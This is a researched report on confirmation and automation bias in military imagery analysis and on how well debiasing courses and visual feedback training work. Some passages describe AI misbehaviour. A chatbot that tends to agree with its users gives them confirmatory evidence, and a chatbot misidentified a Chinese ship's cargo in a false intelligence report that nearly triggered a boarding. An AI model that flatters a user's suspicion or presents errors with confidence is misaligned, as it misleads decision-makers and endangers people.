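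Other research that Rosbach and colleagues review suggests that false confirmation can account for a large share of errors. When physicians assessed the risk of repeated ear infections with help from AI, almost none revised a wrong judgement that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two-thirds of the errors in the study. In another experiment, people agreed more with an AI that made human-like errors than with an equally accurate one whose errors looked strange to them. This preference is unfortunate because an AI is more useful as a second opinion when its errors differ from people's.

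Software that answers questions creates a further problem because the user can tell it what to look for. An analyst who suspects that a walled building is a bomb factory might ask a chatbot to search months of reports for supporting evidence. The chatbot might find sacks of powder, gas cylinders, men working through the night and vans leaving before dawn. All of this may be accurate, but the building could be a bakery, and a request for evidence of a bakery would have returned the same list.

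This combines confirmation bias with automation bias. The analyst's suspicion shapes the search, but the resulting neat list looks like the product of an independent search. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users makes this worse. Washington Technology quotes researchers at Princeton who found that the ordinary behaviour of a popular chatbot had much the same effect as giving people confirmatory evidence, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". The analyst could instead ask which observations would differ between a bomb factory and a bakery, such as bread deliveries to shops, and then look for those.

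### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the military began planning to intercept the ship. *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US-China military confrontation*, The Tribune's account of the CNN story, says that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report.

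They found that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which went out through military channels. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

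The account depends on anonymous sources, four of whom described the plan to intercept the ship. US Central Command did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. It is also unclear what checks the report went through before it reached the operation's planners, as TechRadar's *It almost started a war* points out, and whether the analyst knew the chatbot had made a mistake.

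The second use of AI is also a warning for imagery work, although no one misread an image in this case. An analyst who sees a box on a screen can tell that software produced it. When the same claim appears as a sentence in a standard report, readers may assume that a person weighed the evidence. A commander who already suspected the ship could then have taken the report as independent confirmation. Officials stopped the operation after checking how the report had been made.

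The Tribune also relays a concern among CNN's sources that young analysts, who are more used to AI tools, may trust them too readily. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and Horowitz and Kahn's results only partly fit it. The chance of people switching their answer on an algorithm's advice rose from 19% among those least familiar with AI to a peak of 29%, but fell to 22% among the most familiar, so more familiarity does not always mean more trust.

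Knowing exactly what the analyst asked the chatbot would help explain the error more than knowing the analyst's age. Accepting the wrong answer looks like automation bias if the analyst asked what the ship was carrying. But if the analyst asked whether the cargo could be part of a nuclear programme, they may already have suspected that it was, and the chatbot may only have supported that suspicion.

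## What do armed forces require and teach?

Five months after the Kabul strike, the US Secretary of Defense ordered a plan to reduce harm to civilians, and the plan made training on cognitive bias a written requirement. Other offices wrote separate rules for people who use AI. Public documents cover the requirements well, but they give only patchy information about which courses have been written and hardly any about whether imagery analysts have taken them.

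### What the rules demand

The fifth of 11 objectives in the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) is to reduce the misidentification of targets. The plan treats cognitive bias, such as confirmation bias, as one cause of misidentification. Of the objective's 11 actions, four concern training and another sets up a school for red teams, groups that argue against the prevailing view. Ten of the actions were due by the end of September 2023 and the last by September 2025.

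| Who had to act | What they had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Combatant commands, such as Central Command, which run military operations | Teach people to counter bias before they deploy, when they arrive and during exercises | 2023 |
| The Joint Staff and the armed services | Add the subject to military education, operations-centre training and the exercises that certify units | 2023 |
| The services and intelligence organisations | Review technical training for imagery analysts, and add suitable material on identifying civilians and telling them from combatants | 2023 |
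| The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a new office | Review existing bias training for people involved in targeting, and propose improvements | 2025 |

The action on imagery analysts does not mention bias. A service could comply by adding pictures of farmers carrying shovels to its course without explaining confirmation bias, or it could review the course and decide that it needed nothing new. The Pentagon deliberately left the actions under this objective flexible so that commanders could adapt them to their missions, so none of the four specifies training hours, topics or a pass mark, or requires anyone to measure whether analysts make fewer mistakes after the training.

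The deadlines were also in an odd order, since commands had to start teaching two years before the centre had to review what they taught. The gap could have been useful if someone had tested the trainees from those two years, but the plan asked the centre to review courses and methods rather than trainees' test scores.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, was reissued in January 2023. It requires adequate training so that operators and commanders understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and it requires periodic reviews of that training. It is arguable whether the training requirement covers an analyst who confirms the labels that software puts on objects in drone video, because such software is not obviously a weapon, even if someone later fires a missile at one of those objects.

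The United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of other states have endorsed it. Under Provision G, states should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they understand its capabilities and limitations and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The provision does not mention algorithm aversion, but teaching the system's capabilities as seriously as its limitations should also reduce the risk of algorithm aversion.

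British policy is more general. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence requires personnel to have suitable training in the AI tools they use and to understand those tools at a level that fits their role. For some jobs, this may include knowing how a system can fail and when not to use it. In *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the ministry's senior officers for responsible AI review its progress since 2024 in putting its policy into practice.

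*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021), from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, includes education and human factors among the topics that developers and commanders should consider. It is a research report rather than an order. Both countries' documents focus on the AI system, whereas the misidentification objective in the US plan focuses on the person and does not mention software. An analyst who expects a bomber and sees the software label a car as a threat needs both kinds of training.

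### What the courses contain

The centre's two courses have the fullest public descriptions, which appear in the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026), who reviewed how the Pentagon carried out the action plan, mentions a third course. It belongs to Joint Special Operations Command, which directs some of the military's most sensitive raids and strikes.

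| Course | Length | Published content | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations, taught since the 2024 financial year | Not stated | Investigations, the civilian environment, targeting, and harm to civilians from cyber, naval and space operations | A "matrix game" |
| Certification for staff who assess civilian harm, piloted in June 2025 | One week | Past US operations in Iraq, Syria and the Balkans, handling reports from local people, and misidentification as a cause of harm | Assessing harm in a simulated large-scale war |
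| Joint Special Operations Command's bias training | Not stated | Cognitive bias | Not stated |

The Foundations course is mainly for people whose job is to prevent, investigate or respond to civilian harm. Trainers taught it at every regional command and around Washington, and 212 people completed it in the year to September 2025. One day covered information from outside the military, with help from aid organisations and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Including this was sensible because the strike cell in Kabul did not know where a US aid organisation had its office.

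A matrix game is a wargame based on discussion. Players say what they want to do and argue why it would work, and an umpire or a roll of the dice settles the result. A game like this can show whether an officer thinks to ask what else a building might be. It does not count misses and false alarms, so a good performance would not show that the officer can tell a child from an adult on infrared video. The annual report gives no results from the game.

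The week-long course teaches people to work out whether a strike harmed civilians and why. The assessments they go on to make could help imagery instructors, because a good assessment establishes ground truth. A school could turn the assessed footage into test clips and mix them with clips from strikes that hit the intended target.

Joint Special Operations Command ordered its units to include bias training in mission rehearsals and deployment preparation. A rehearsal seems a better setting than a lecture hall, since trainees can catch themselves misreading a scene much like the one they are about to watch. But the inspector general doesn't describe the lessons or their results, so the training could be anything from an hour of slides to a week of scored practice on real video.

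Analysts also pick up expectations from training that isn't about bias. The centre's staff observed several large Army exercises and concluded that a lack of realistic civilians was a problem in all of them. If, for example, nine in ten people digging beside roads in an exercise are planting bombs, but only one in ten are where the trainees will deploy, then an ambiguous object that triples the odds of a bomb would justify 96% confidence in the exercise and 25% in the field. Analysts who kept the exercise's expectations in the field would be far too confident, even if they judged the object correctly. Adding more farmers to the exercise might help them more than a lesson on bias, and the centre began building a model of civilian life partly to make exercises more realistic.

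The legal scholar Krebs proposes training on the technology's limits, its blind spots and the biases it can encourage, which is broader than a course on confirmation bias. Exercises with degraded or cropped images could cover the limits and blind spots. In a lesson on biases, two groups could receive the same clip with different warnings and then compare their reports.

An instructor can mark answers from the lessons on limits and blind spots more easily than awareness of bias, because an analyst can know the definition of a bias and still make the error. Krebs bases her proposal on past errors and psychology, and she did not test it as a course. The proposal is also slightly at odds with her complaint that armed forces use bias to blame the analyst's mind, because analysts sent on a course are again expected to fix the problem. Training the commanders who rely on their reports would partly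 answer that objection.

In 2024, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, launched GEOINT Responsible AI Training, a course for people who build or use AI. ("GEOINT" is short for geospatial intelligence.) Because the students include people who work with imagery, their scores on labelled pictures before and after the course would be more relevant to imagery training than any results the matrix game could provide.

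### What the Pentagon has carried out

The inspector general's staff examined all 133 actions in the plan and found that the Pentagon had not fully achieved any of the 11 objectives by the September 2025 deadline. In February 2025 they had rated the misidentification objective "partially complete". This is a broad rating, which under their definitions means that between two and five of the objective's 11 actions were complete or "mostly complete". An action could be mostly complete if more than half of the organisations responsible for it were on track, even if none had finished.

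By July 2025 they had downgraded this and every other objective to "at risk" because one or more organisations had stopped work. The rating does not mean that all bias training had ended. A Pentagon policy official told the reviewers that the tracking system's data was incomplete and inaccurate, though the Joint Staff insisted that it had checked what the commands reported.

Some training took place besides the special operations course. The Army reopened its red team school and held a six-week class in autumn 2023, but it later stopped funding the instructors. Several commands had also begun including civilian harm in their exercises.

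The commands still lacked clear, standard training on bias. Most had not carried out strikes recently and had little experience to draw on, but they had to write much of their own guidance and training. The inspector general recommended that the Joint Staff and the centre give them sample materials, including a bias course. The Joint Staff replied that it already shared such materials and could not speed up its process for learning lessons. The Pentagon's policy chief agreed to work on standardising the materials by 31 December 2026. The inspector general considered the recommendation unresolved because neither reply explained how it would be carried out.

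A dispute about wording shows why standard teaching matters. The plan required the Joint Staff to standardise the terms that intelligence and operations staff use for levels of certainty, and the Joint Staff put a common set into its doctrine. The inspector general objected that doctrine is only advice, and that the Joint Staff had not set the level of confidence required to identify a target. The Joint Staff answered that the plan had required only common terms, which is a fair literal reading. But if commanders require different levels of confidence, an instructor who teaches analysts to write "probably a combatant" cannot tell them whether "probably" is enough for a strike.

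The public version of the review contains no separate finding on whether the services reviewed their technical training for imagery analysts. The centre's annual report for 2025 does not mention its own review of bias training, which was due that year. These omissions are weak evidence that nothing happened, because parts of the inspector general's report are redacted and a service could have revised its imagery course without announcing it. Still, the two actions closest to imagery analysts' work have no public result more than a year after the final deadline.

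During the same period, the centre's staff fell from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September. In February 2025, two senior officials separately proposed shrinking or abolishing the centre, and in May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires it to exist. By April 2026, the Defence Secretary had not announced a decision, but organisations across the Pentagon had already cut money and staff. A defence official told The Intercept (2026) that the centre had just been "hitting its stride" in late 2024.

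All the top commanders whom Defence Secretary Hegseth polled in 2025 said he should keep the civilian protection programme intact (Rose and Allam, 2026, *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*). Rose and Allam reported in August 2026 that the Pentagon was considering restoring part of the programme. In October, Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm with technical experts and some foreign allies, The Straits Times reported. Neither development is much evidence of whether imagery analysts will receive more training.

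The Pentagon would have needed more than extra staff to show whether the training worked. In March 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measures for the effects of the action plan. Some officials had told GAO that they did not know what would count as an improvement. The Pentagon rejected the recommendation and had taken no further action on it by October 2024.

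The centre built a chatbot-style assistant that helps military staff analyse information about civilians. In a 2025 exercise, the tool cut the time one team needed to validate that information by 97%. The annual report gives no error rate for the faster work. The tool could help analysts find out who lives near a target, but they would also need to know when to distrust it.

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division helps manage education on the department's AI guidelines, but a GAO report of 14 October 2026 found it badly understaffed. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that only three of the division's 10 authorised posts were filled in February, and that officials did not expect to fill the rest while the office was being reorganised. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy were unfinished.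 A council meant to help different parts of the Pentagon share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that the shortage could make it harder to teach service members about AI. He thinks service members need to recognise when not to leave a decision to a machine, rather than accept its judgement by default. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the staff shortage and give the council a formal charter, but neither step would require a course on automation bias or a test of whether it works.

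KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the GAO also surveyed officials working on 10 AI projects, including tools that identify targets or process surveillance. Six said that their teams had identified risks in using the systems on operations. A team that looks for risks should find some, so this is not necessarily bad news. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described the principles as a memo rather than a binding instruction. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so ten answers cannot show how common these problems are.

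Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. This matters for training because, without a record of the software's errors in use, an instructor can warn analysts about automation bias but cannot tell them how much to rely on the software.

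## Does teaching people about cognitive biases improve their judgement?

The Pentagon's plan requires commands to teach people about bias but does not specify how. Most courses that researchers have tested build on steps that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff proposed in 1982: telling people about a bias, explaining which way it pushes their judgement, giving them feedback, and coaching them in how to counter it. The table applies these steps to a class of imagery analysts who have heard that a bomb is about to leave a certain house.

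| Step | In class | What it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Name the bias and its direction | The instructor explains that a warning can make harmless acts look like preparations for an attack | Trainees recognise when they are at risk and which way to correct |
| Show trainees their own errors | A trainee reports "explosives", then learns that the containers held water | Trainees stop assuming that only other people are biased |
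| Give feedback on more examples | The trainee learns after each clip whether the report was right | Trainees find out how far to correct without going too far |
| Practise a counter-strategy | Before reporting, the trainee lists what would disprove the first reading | Trainees look for different evidence |

The counter-strategy gives analysts something specific to check during a shift, which a general reminder to beware of bias would not. An analyst who suspects explosives could ask what the video would show if the containers held water. The men might have filled them at a tap, for example, so the analyst could replay the earlier footage to look for that.

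### The Sirius games

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a programme called Sirius to find out whether computer games could reduce bias. IARPA chose six biases that it thought affected all kinds of intelligence analysis. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested two games against two 30-minute training videos. The participants were people in Pittsburgh, mostly young and with some university education, rather than working analysts.

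In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes judgements from limited evidence. After each round, experts explain the biases, and the player sees how biased their own choices were and then does practice problems with immediate feedback. The video covers the same biases with acted examples and advice on avoiding them, but has no practice or personal feedback.

The researchers randomly assigned people to play a game or watch a video. The main results of the first experiment came from 160 players and 83 viewers, and the second experiment had similar numbers. Participants answered written problems before the training, straight after it, and online 8 or 12 weeks later. About a fifth did not complete the last test in time. A score of 100 meant every answer was biased.

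| Training | Fall in bias score straight after | Fall at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% (8 weeks) |
| First video | 19% | 20% (8 weeks) |
| Second game | 32% | 24% (12 weeks) |
| Second video | 26% | 19% (12 weeks) |

The first game and video covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than other people) and the fundamental attribution error. An analyst who makes this last error attributes people's behaviour to character and neglects their situation, for example by assuming that a driver who speeds away from a checkpoint is a militant when he is only frightened. The second game and video covered anchoring, representativeness and projection, which is assuming that others think and feel as one does.

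Results for confirmation bias, the bias that investigators blamed in Kabul, were weaker than these overall scores. The game's effect size for that bias was 1.09 (large by psychologists' conventions) straight after training, but 0.58 (medium) eight weeks later. The video's effect was small at both points (0.38 and 0.26).

Participants also took a test of whether they could recognise the biases and tell them apart. The average score rose from 35 to 69 out of 100 among people who watched the first video, and from 36 to 59 among those who played the first game. The video was better at teaching people to recognise biases, even though the game reduced those biases more. An armed force that judges its courses by a quiz on definitions could therefore choose the one that reduces bias less.

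Everyone in these experiments received some training, so the falls in bias include any improvement from repeated testing. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a 2017 comparison by Rhodes and colleagues that included people who watched a video unrelated to bias. They also became less biased over eight weeks, but improved less than people who played bias-training games. Repeated testing therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of the improvement. In the second part of the comparison, the games' advantage over a training video had disappeared after 12 weeks.

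### A decision without a reminder

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others doubted that bias training helps in ordinary work where, unlike in a test full of trick questions, nothing prompts people to use it. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether it does on 290 graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school.

The students had signed up to play the first Sirius game as free training in managerial decision-making. In one of their regular classes, each also had to decide whether a motor-racing team should enter a race. Some did this before playing the game and others after. Nobody told them the exercise was related to the game.

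The researchers gave students a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The students had to decide whether to race or withdraw. The potential winnings were a reason to race, and a graph of past engine failures seemed to show no clear link with temperature. But students who compared it with a second graph, of races without failures, could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold, so the right decision was to withdraw.

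Of the untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had already played the game. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally reported this as a 29% reduction. Its abstract on the publisher's website now gives 19%, which is what the article's percentages imply (the 13.4-point difference divided by 72.2). About 13 fewer students in every 100 made the wrong choice.

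Whether students trained before or after the case depended on the timetable and the sessions they chose, not on random assignment, so more careful students might have trained earlier. But the effect remained after adjusting for grades and test scores, and the gap was larger among the 94 students who played the game within three days of the case, before or after. In that group, 48.0% of those who trained before the case chose to race, compared with 72.7% of those who trained after it. Students who booked sessions so close together probably differed less from each other, so self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole result.

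The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Of the 57 students who had trained at least 43 days before the case, 63.2% chose to race. This is not significantly different from the 56.8% of more recently trained students who did so, but in a group this small, the difference from the untrained students could also be due to chance.

It is also unclear what the trained students learned. They wrote fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did, but not significantly more against it. Both groups gave temperature, the decisive evidence, about the same attention in their written answers. The game may have made the trained students better at testing the case for racing, or it may only have made them more cautious.

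Sellier and colleagues tried to rule out caution as an explanation by adjusting for each student's confidence, and the effect of the training remained. But confidence is a poor measure of caution, since a cautious person can be sure that withdrawing is right. A second version of the case, with data showing that the engine would probably hold, would have tested whether trained students also withdrew from races they should have entered.

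### Does the effect last and carry over?

Korteling and colleagues searched for experiments that measured bias at least two weeks after training (retention) or tested whether training changed behaviour in a different, realistic setting (transfer). Twelve of the 52 articles they screened qualified. All 12 measured retention, but none followed people for more than 12 weeks. Only the Paris experiment measured transfer.

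Most of the games still reduced bias at follow-up, and three of the four studies that compared playing once with playing twice found some advantage in playing twice. A 2015 course by Aczel and colleagues, which taught definitions and counter-strategies or had people look for analogies between situations, had weaker results. Four weeks later, no single bias had fallen significantly, although a combined score for four statistical errors improved after the analogy training.

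The review concluded that there is "currently insufficient evidence" that such training will substantially improve people's decisions in real life. This seems right, particularly because much of the positive evidence comes from one research programme and covers the same six biases. Studies that found no effect may also have gone unpublished.

Korteling and colleagues are too harsh on the Paris experiment in one respect. They say it showed transfer in about 19% of the students, which they consider low, but that figure compares how often two groups chose to race and does not measure what share of the students benefited from the game. They make a better point when they suggest that the students may have learned a trick, such as looking for evidence against a hypothesis, without becoming less inclined to favour their own beliefs. Such a trick could still be useful to armed forces if analysts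 remembered to apply it to video.

Researchers do not yet know whether the Paris result would hold elsewhere. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* says that it comes from a single field experiment and needs replication in other domains. A student thesis, *Can cognitive biases in risk assessment be improved with a single training intervention?*, reports that another short course reduced confirmation bias, but the study tested students only immediately after the training.

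Evidence from other professions is mixed. The 2019 review *Interventions to Mitigate Bias in Social Work Decision-Making* found one study in which an online course reportedly reduced errors and another in which asking people to consider the opposite had no effect. CREST, a British centre for security research, reviewed 38 studies in *What reduces implicit bias in high stakes professional judgement* and found that anti-bias training may raise awareness but does not consistently lead to fairer decisions. Most of those studies concern bias about race or gender, so they are only a loose guide to how analysts interpret a warning.

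### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies already had their own strategy for countering bias, a grid method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which half the participants used in the battleship experiment. Richards Heuer set it out in a book the CIA published in 1999. His chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls it "a surprisingly effective, proven process", and US and British manuals for analysts later recommended it.

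Analysts first list all plausible explanations and relevant evidence, then fill in a grid comparing each piece of evidence with each explanation. They remove evidence that fits all the explanations equally well and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. Finally, they check whether the conclusion depends on one doubtful item and note which later observations would change it.

Suppose a drone films a long vehicle that could be a missile launcher, a water tanker or a mobile crane.

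| Evidence | Launcher | Water tanker | Crane |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 12 metres long | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Cover over the back | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Moves only at night | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Stops for an hour at a well | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Items against | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An analyst who expected a launcher might have counted the vehicle's length as evidence for it. The grid corrects this likely mistake by showing that the length fits all three explanations, so it does not help choose between them. The analyst might also have ignored the stop at the well, which now counts against the launcher. The launcher still has the fewest items against it, so it ranks first under this method.

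That could easily be the wrong answer. Suppose 80% of launchers have a cover and 80% move only at night, compared with 20% of tankers in each case, while 10% of launchers and 80% of tankers stop at wells. If these features are independent within each vehicle type, the evidence favours a launcher over a tanker by 4 × 4 × 1/8, or 2 to 1. But if the region has 50 tankers for every launcher, the vehicle is still 25 times as likely to be a tanker. The method has no step for considering how common each vehicle is.

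Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, found the same weakness when they tested the method on 50 analysts in training at a UK intelligence organisation. The analysts had 14 months' experience on average. The researchers randomly chose half of them to take a half-day lesson in the method and then use it.

Each analyst had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They received written information on each tribe's size and how common 12 characteristics were within it, such as speaking a certain language. From this information, the researchers could calculate the best answer, which was the tribe he had a 46% chance of belonging to.

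| | Taught ACH | Not taught ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Considered how useful each item was for telling the tribes apart | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working, where this could be checked | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Both groups did only slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing. The lesson made analysts pay more attention to which evidence was useful, but far fewer of them used the sizes of the tribes. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examines the probabilities that analysts gave in the same experiment. The ACH group's probabilities were less consistent with one another and slightly less accurate.

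The groups were so small that the results are compatible with the lesson raising the share of correct choices by almost 30 percentage points or lowering it by more than 20, so a useful benefit remains possible. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed the method's central rule of counting just the evidence against each tribe. The experiment therefore tests what happens when an organisation teaches ACH, not what the method would achieve if analysts followed it exactly.

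The study is also a weak test of whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, because the analysts had no reason to favour any one tribe before they began. The researchers told the untrained group to consider all four tribes, identify the most useful evidence and explain why they rejected the alternatives. These instructions already contained much of the method, and 16 of the 25 untrained analysts drew a grid.

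Dhami and colleagues argue that if the method doesn't help on such a tidy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help on a real one, where evidence is incomplete and often unreliable. This does not quite follow, because analysts can see all the alternatives in a simple problem anyway, but may need a method that makes them list other explanations when the problem is confusing. Still, the agencies that recommend the method are responsible for showing that it works. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) did not settle the question either, because its participants showed no bias with or without the method and failed to apply it properly.

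### From written problems to pictures

All the evidence in the tribe problem was in words. Imagery analysts first have to decide which words fit the shapes on the screen, and a warning can influence that decision. If an analyst watching the culvert writes "men laying a wire" in the grid when the object is a water pipe, the pipe will count as evidence of a bomb. Writing "men laying a long, thin object" would leave both possibilities open, but none of these experiments tested whether a lesson on bias leads analysts to write more neutral descriptions.

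Knowing about an error does not necessarily change how a picture looks. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads at their ends, pointing outwards on one line and inwards on the other. One line still looks longer, even to people who have just measured both. Similarly, a shovel may still look like a rifle to an analyst trained to recognise cognitive biases.

The analyst can still behave differently. People who have measured the lines report that they are equal, even though they still look unequal. An analyst can report a long object that might be a rifle or a shovel, and a sensor operator can zoom out to see whether the rest of the village is digging too. Training may therefore affect where crews look and what they report, even if it doesn't change their perception. It is less likely to help with things they never notice, such as a child at the edge of the frame,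 unless the counter-strategy includes a reminder to search for children.

The positive results make this kind of benefit plausible. The Pittsburgh test included three kinds of confirmation-bias problem that the game had not taught, and players improved on those too, with an effect size of 0.79 straight after the game and 0.65 eight weeks later. The Paris students had to interpret graphs and received no reminder of their training. Neither result would be likely if people had learned only how to answer the game's own questions. The game also takes only an hour, so even a much smaller benefit could justify using it.

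Practice on the test may explain some of the Pittsburgh improvement, though. After eight weeks, the game's effect on the kinds of problem it taught had shrunk to 0.24, and it would be odd for the effect to last longer on problems it never covered.

Both experiments also rewarded people for doubting the first hypothesis. The Pittsburgh test scored confirming answers as biased, and in the Paris experiment withdrawing was always the right choice. In a real operation, some warnings are true, and an analyst who has learned to look for innocent explanations may mistake a real bomb for something harmless.

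An armed force could test this by randomly choosing half a class of imagery analysts to play the game. Some weeks later, instructors could show everyone video clips with known answers as part of an ordinary exercise, without mentioning bias. Half the clips would come with a true warning and half with a false one. The instructors would count both misses and false alarms to see whether the game had only made the trained analysts more cautious.

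## Does practice on images with feedback reduce misses and false alarms?

A course on bias teaches analysts a rule, such as "list what would disprove your first reading", which they must then remember to apply. Visual practice trains image reading directly. Trainees judge one picture after another and learn immediately whether each answer was right. After a few hundred pictures, they may distinguish missile launchers from farm trailers more reliably, even if they can't explain how.

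Practice can teach people which features distinguish a launcher from a trailer, which raises their sensitivity. It also gives them a sense of how often launchers appear, which moves their decision threshold.

### Learning which features matter

A trainee might start by calling every long vehicle a launcher. Feedback on a few long trailers shows that length is a poor guide, and the trainee begins to use a better feature, such as wheel spacing. But people can learn a useless feature in the same way. If the instructor took all the launcher images from early-morning flights, long shadows would predict the right answer, and a trainee could score well without learning anything about launchers. Each kind of vehicle therefore needs to appear in varied light, on varied ground and from varied angles. *Benchmarking Human Performance for Visual Search of Aerial Images* found that an object's size, colour,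 clarity and distance from the centre of the image all affected how well people found it, so a practice set should vary those too.

Learning to read hard images takes a lot of practice. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, people searched low-resolution radar pictures for four types of hostile vehicle among similar-looking ones. After each picture, a coach showed them which of their choices were right. Earlier research with this task found that people needed several hundred pictures to master it. According to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, airport screeners also develop their skill over many hours and need repeated training to keep it. The briefing and test in Boettcher's Army experiment took less than an hour, but those observers were learning from clear pictures.

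Trainees may also benefit from studying harmless objects. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* describes four experiments in which novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted items and then searched simulated bags for prohibited ones. The training improved their sensitivity. This method could suit imagery analysts, since an instructor cannot film every weapon an analyst might meet but can easily film irrigation pipes, water containers and men digging ditches. Someone would have to test it on aerial pictures, where a pipe may be only a few pixels wide.

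### Short bursts of frequent targets

Practice might also help people miss fewer rare targets. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tested seven possible remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Peltier and Becker (2017) report in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* that only one raised detection. The researchers broke up long stretches in which weapons were rare and people got no feedback with short bursts in which half the bags contained a weapon and people got full feedback. People then caught more of the rare weapons but also raised more false alarms. The bursts had apparently made them more willing to report a weapon without making them any better at telling weapons from harmless objects.

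Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) write in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that the lower threshold persisted when weapons became rare again. They cite the 2007 research and a later study of newly trained US airport screeners.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* repeated the burst method with 102 students who searched for a T among Ls. One display in ten contained a T. Some students had a burst of 50 displays with feedback halfway through, while others had 50 extra displays, all containing a T, scattered through the task. Both groups found more of the rare Ts than they did without the extra displays, and their false alarms did not increase.

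The researchers think this was a gain in sensitivity, but false alarms were too rare for them to calculate d′. In a later version with 81 students, the overall hit rate rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. A lower threshold for reporting a target could also have produced that gain. If sensitivity had stayed the same and false alarms had started at 1%, they would have risen to only about 1.5%. That is less than one extra false alarm per student over 120 displays without a target, which the experiment could easily have failed to detect.

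Eye tracking gives better evidence that more than the threshold changed. Without the extra displays, 32 students failed to look at the target in 17.8% of the displays that contained one. With them, the figure fell to 12.5%. The students looked first at shapes resembling the target that appeared most often in the extra displays, but did not inspect noticeably more items.

However, when students searched for both Ts and Os but the extra displays contained only one of them, they became no better at finding the other. An analyst who gets bursts of practice on armed pickup trucks may therefore become quicker to look at pickup trucks but no better at spotting children. It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts, because the students did everything in one session. At their recorded speeds, a run of the T search with its extra displays took only about 20 minutes, much less than an analyst's shift.

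### When feedback makes misses more common

Feedback can increase misses when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people sharply raised their threshold for reporting a target when targets became rare, while their sensitivity did not consistently change. The threshold rose more in studies that gave feedback after every picture. An analyst who watches 100 stretches of road, 98 of them empty, is mostly told "correct, nothing there" and so learns to expect empty roads.

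Studies with and without feedback may have differed in other ways, and usable data existed for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons. But Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments that tested feedback directly. In one set, novices and experts looked for abnormal blood cells. When abnormal cells were rare, both groups raised their threshold for calling a cell abnormal if they received feedback, but not significantly if they received none.

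False feedback can push the threshold the other way. In an experiment that Peltier and Becker describe, researchers told people that they had missed a target in 20% of the displays they had correctly called empty. People then found more real targets but raised more false alarms. Instructors should not use false feedback, because it teaches trainees that harmless scenes contain threats. Accurate feedback could have a similar effect if a unit discussed every missed bomb with its analysts but never mentioned the farmers they had wrongly reported.

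### Threats inserted into real work

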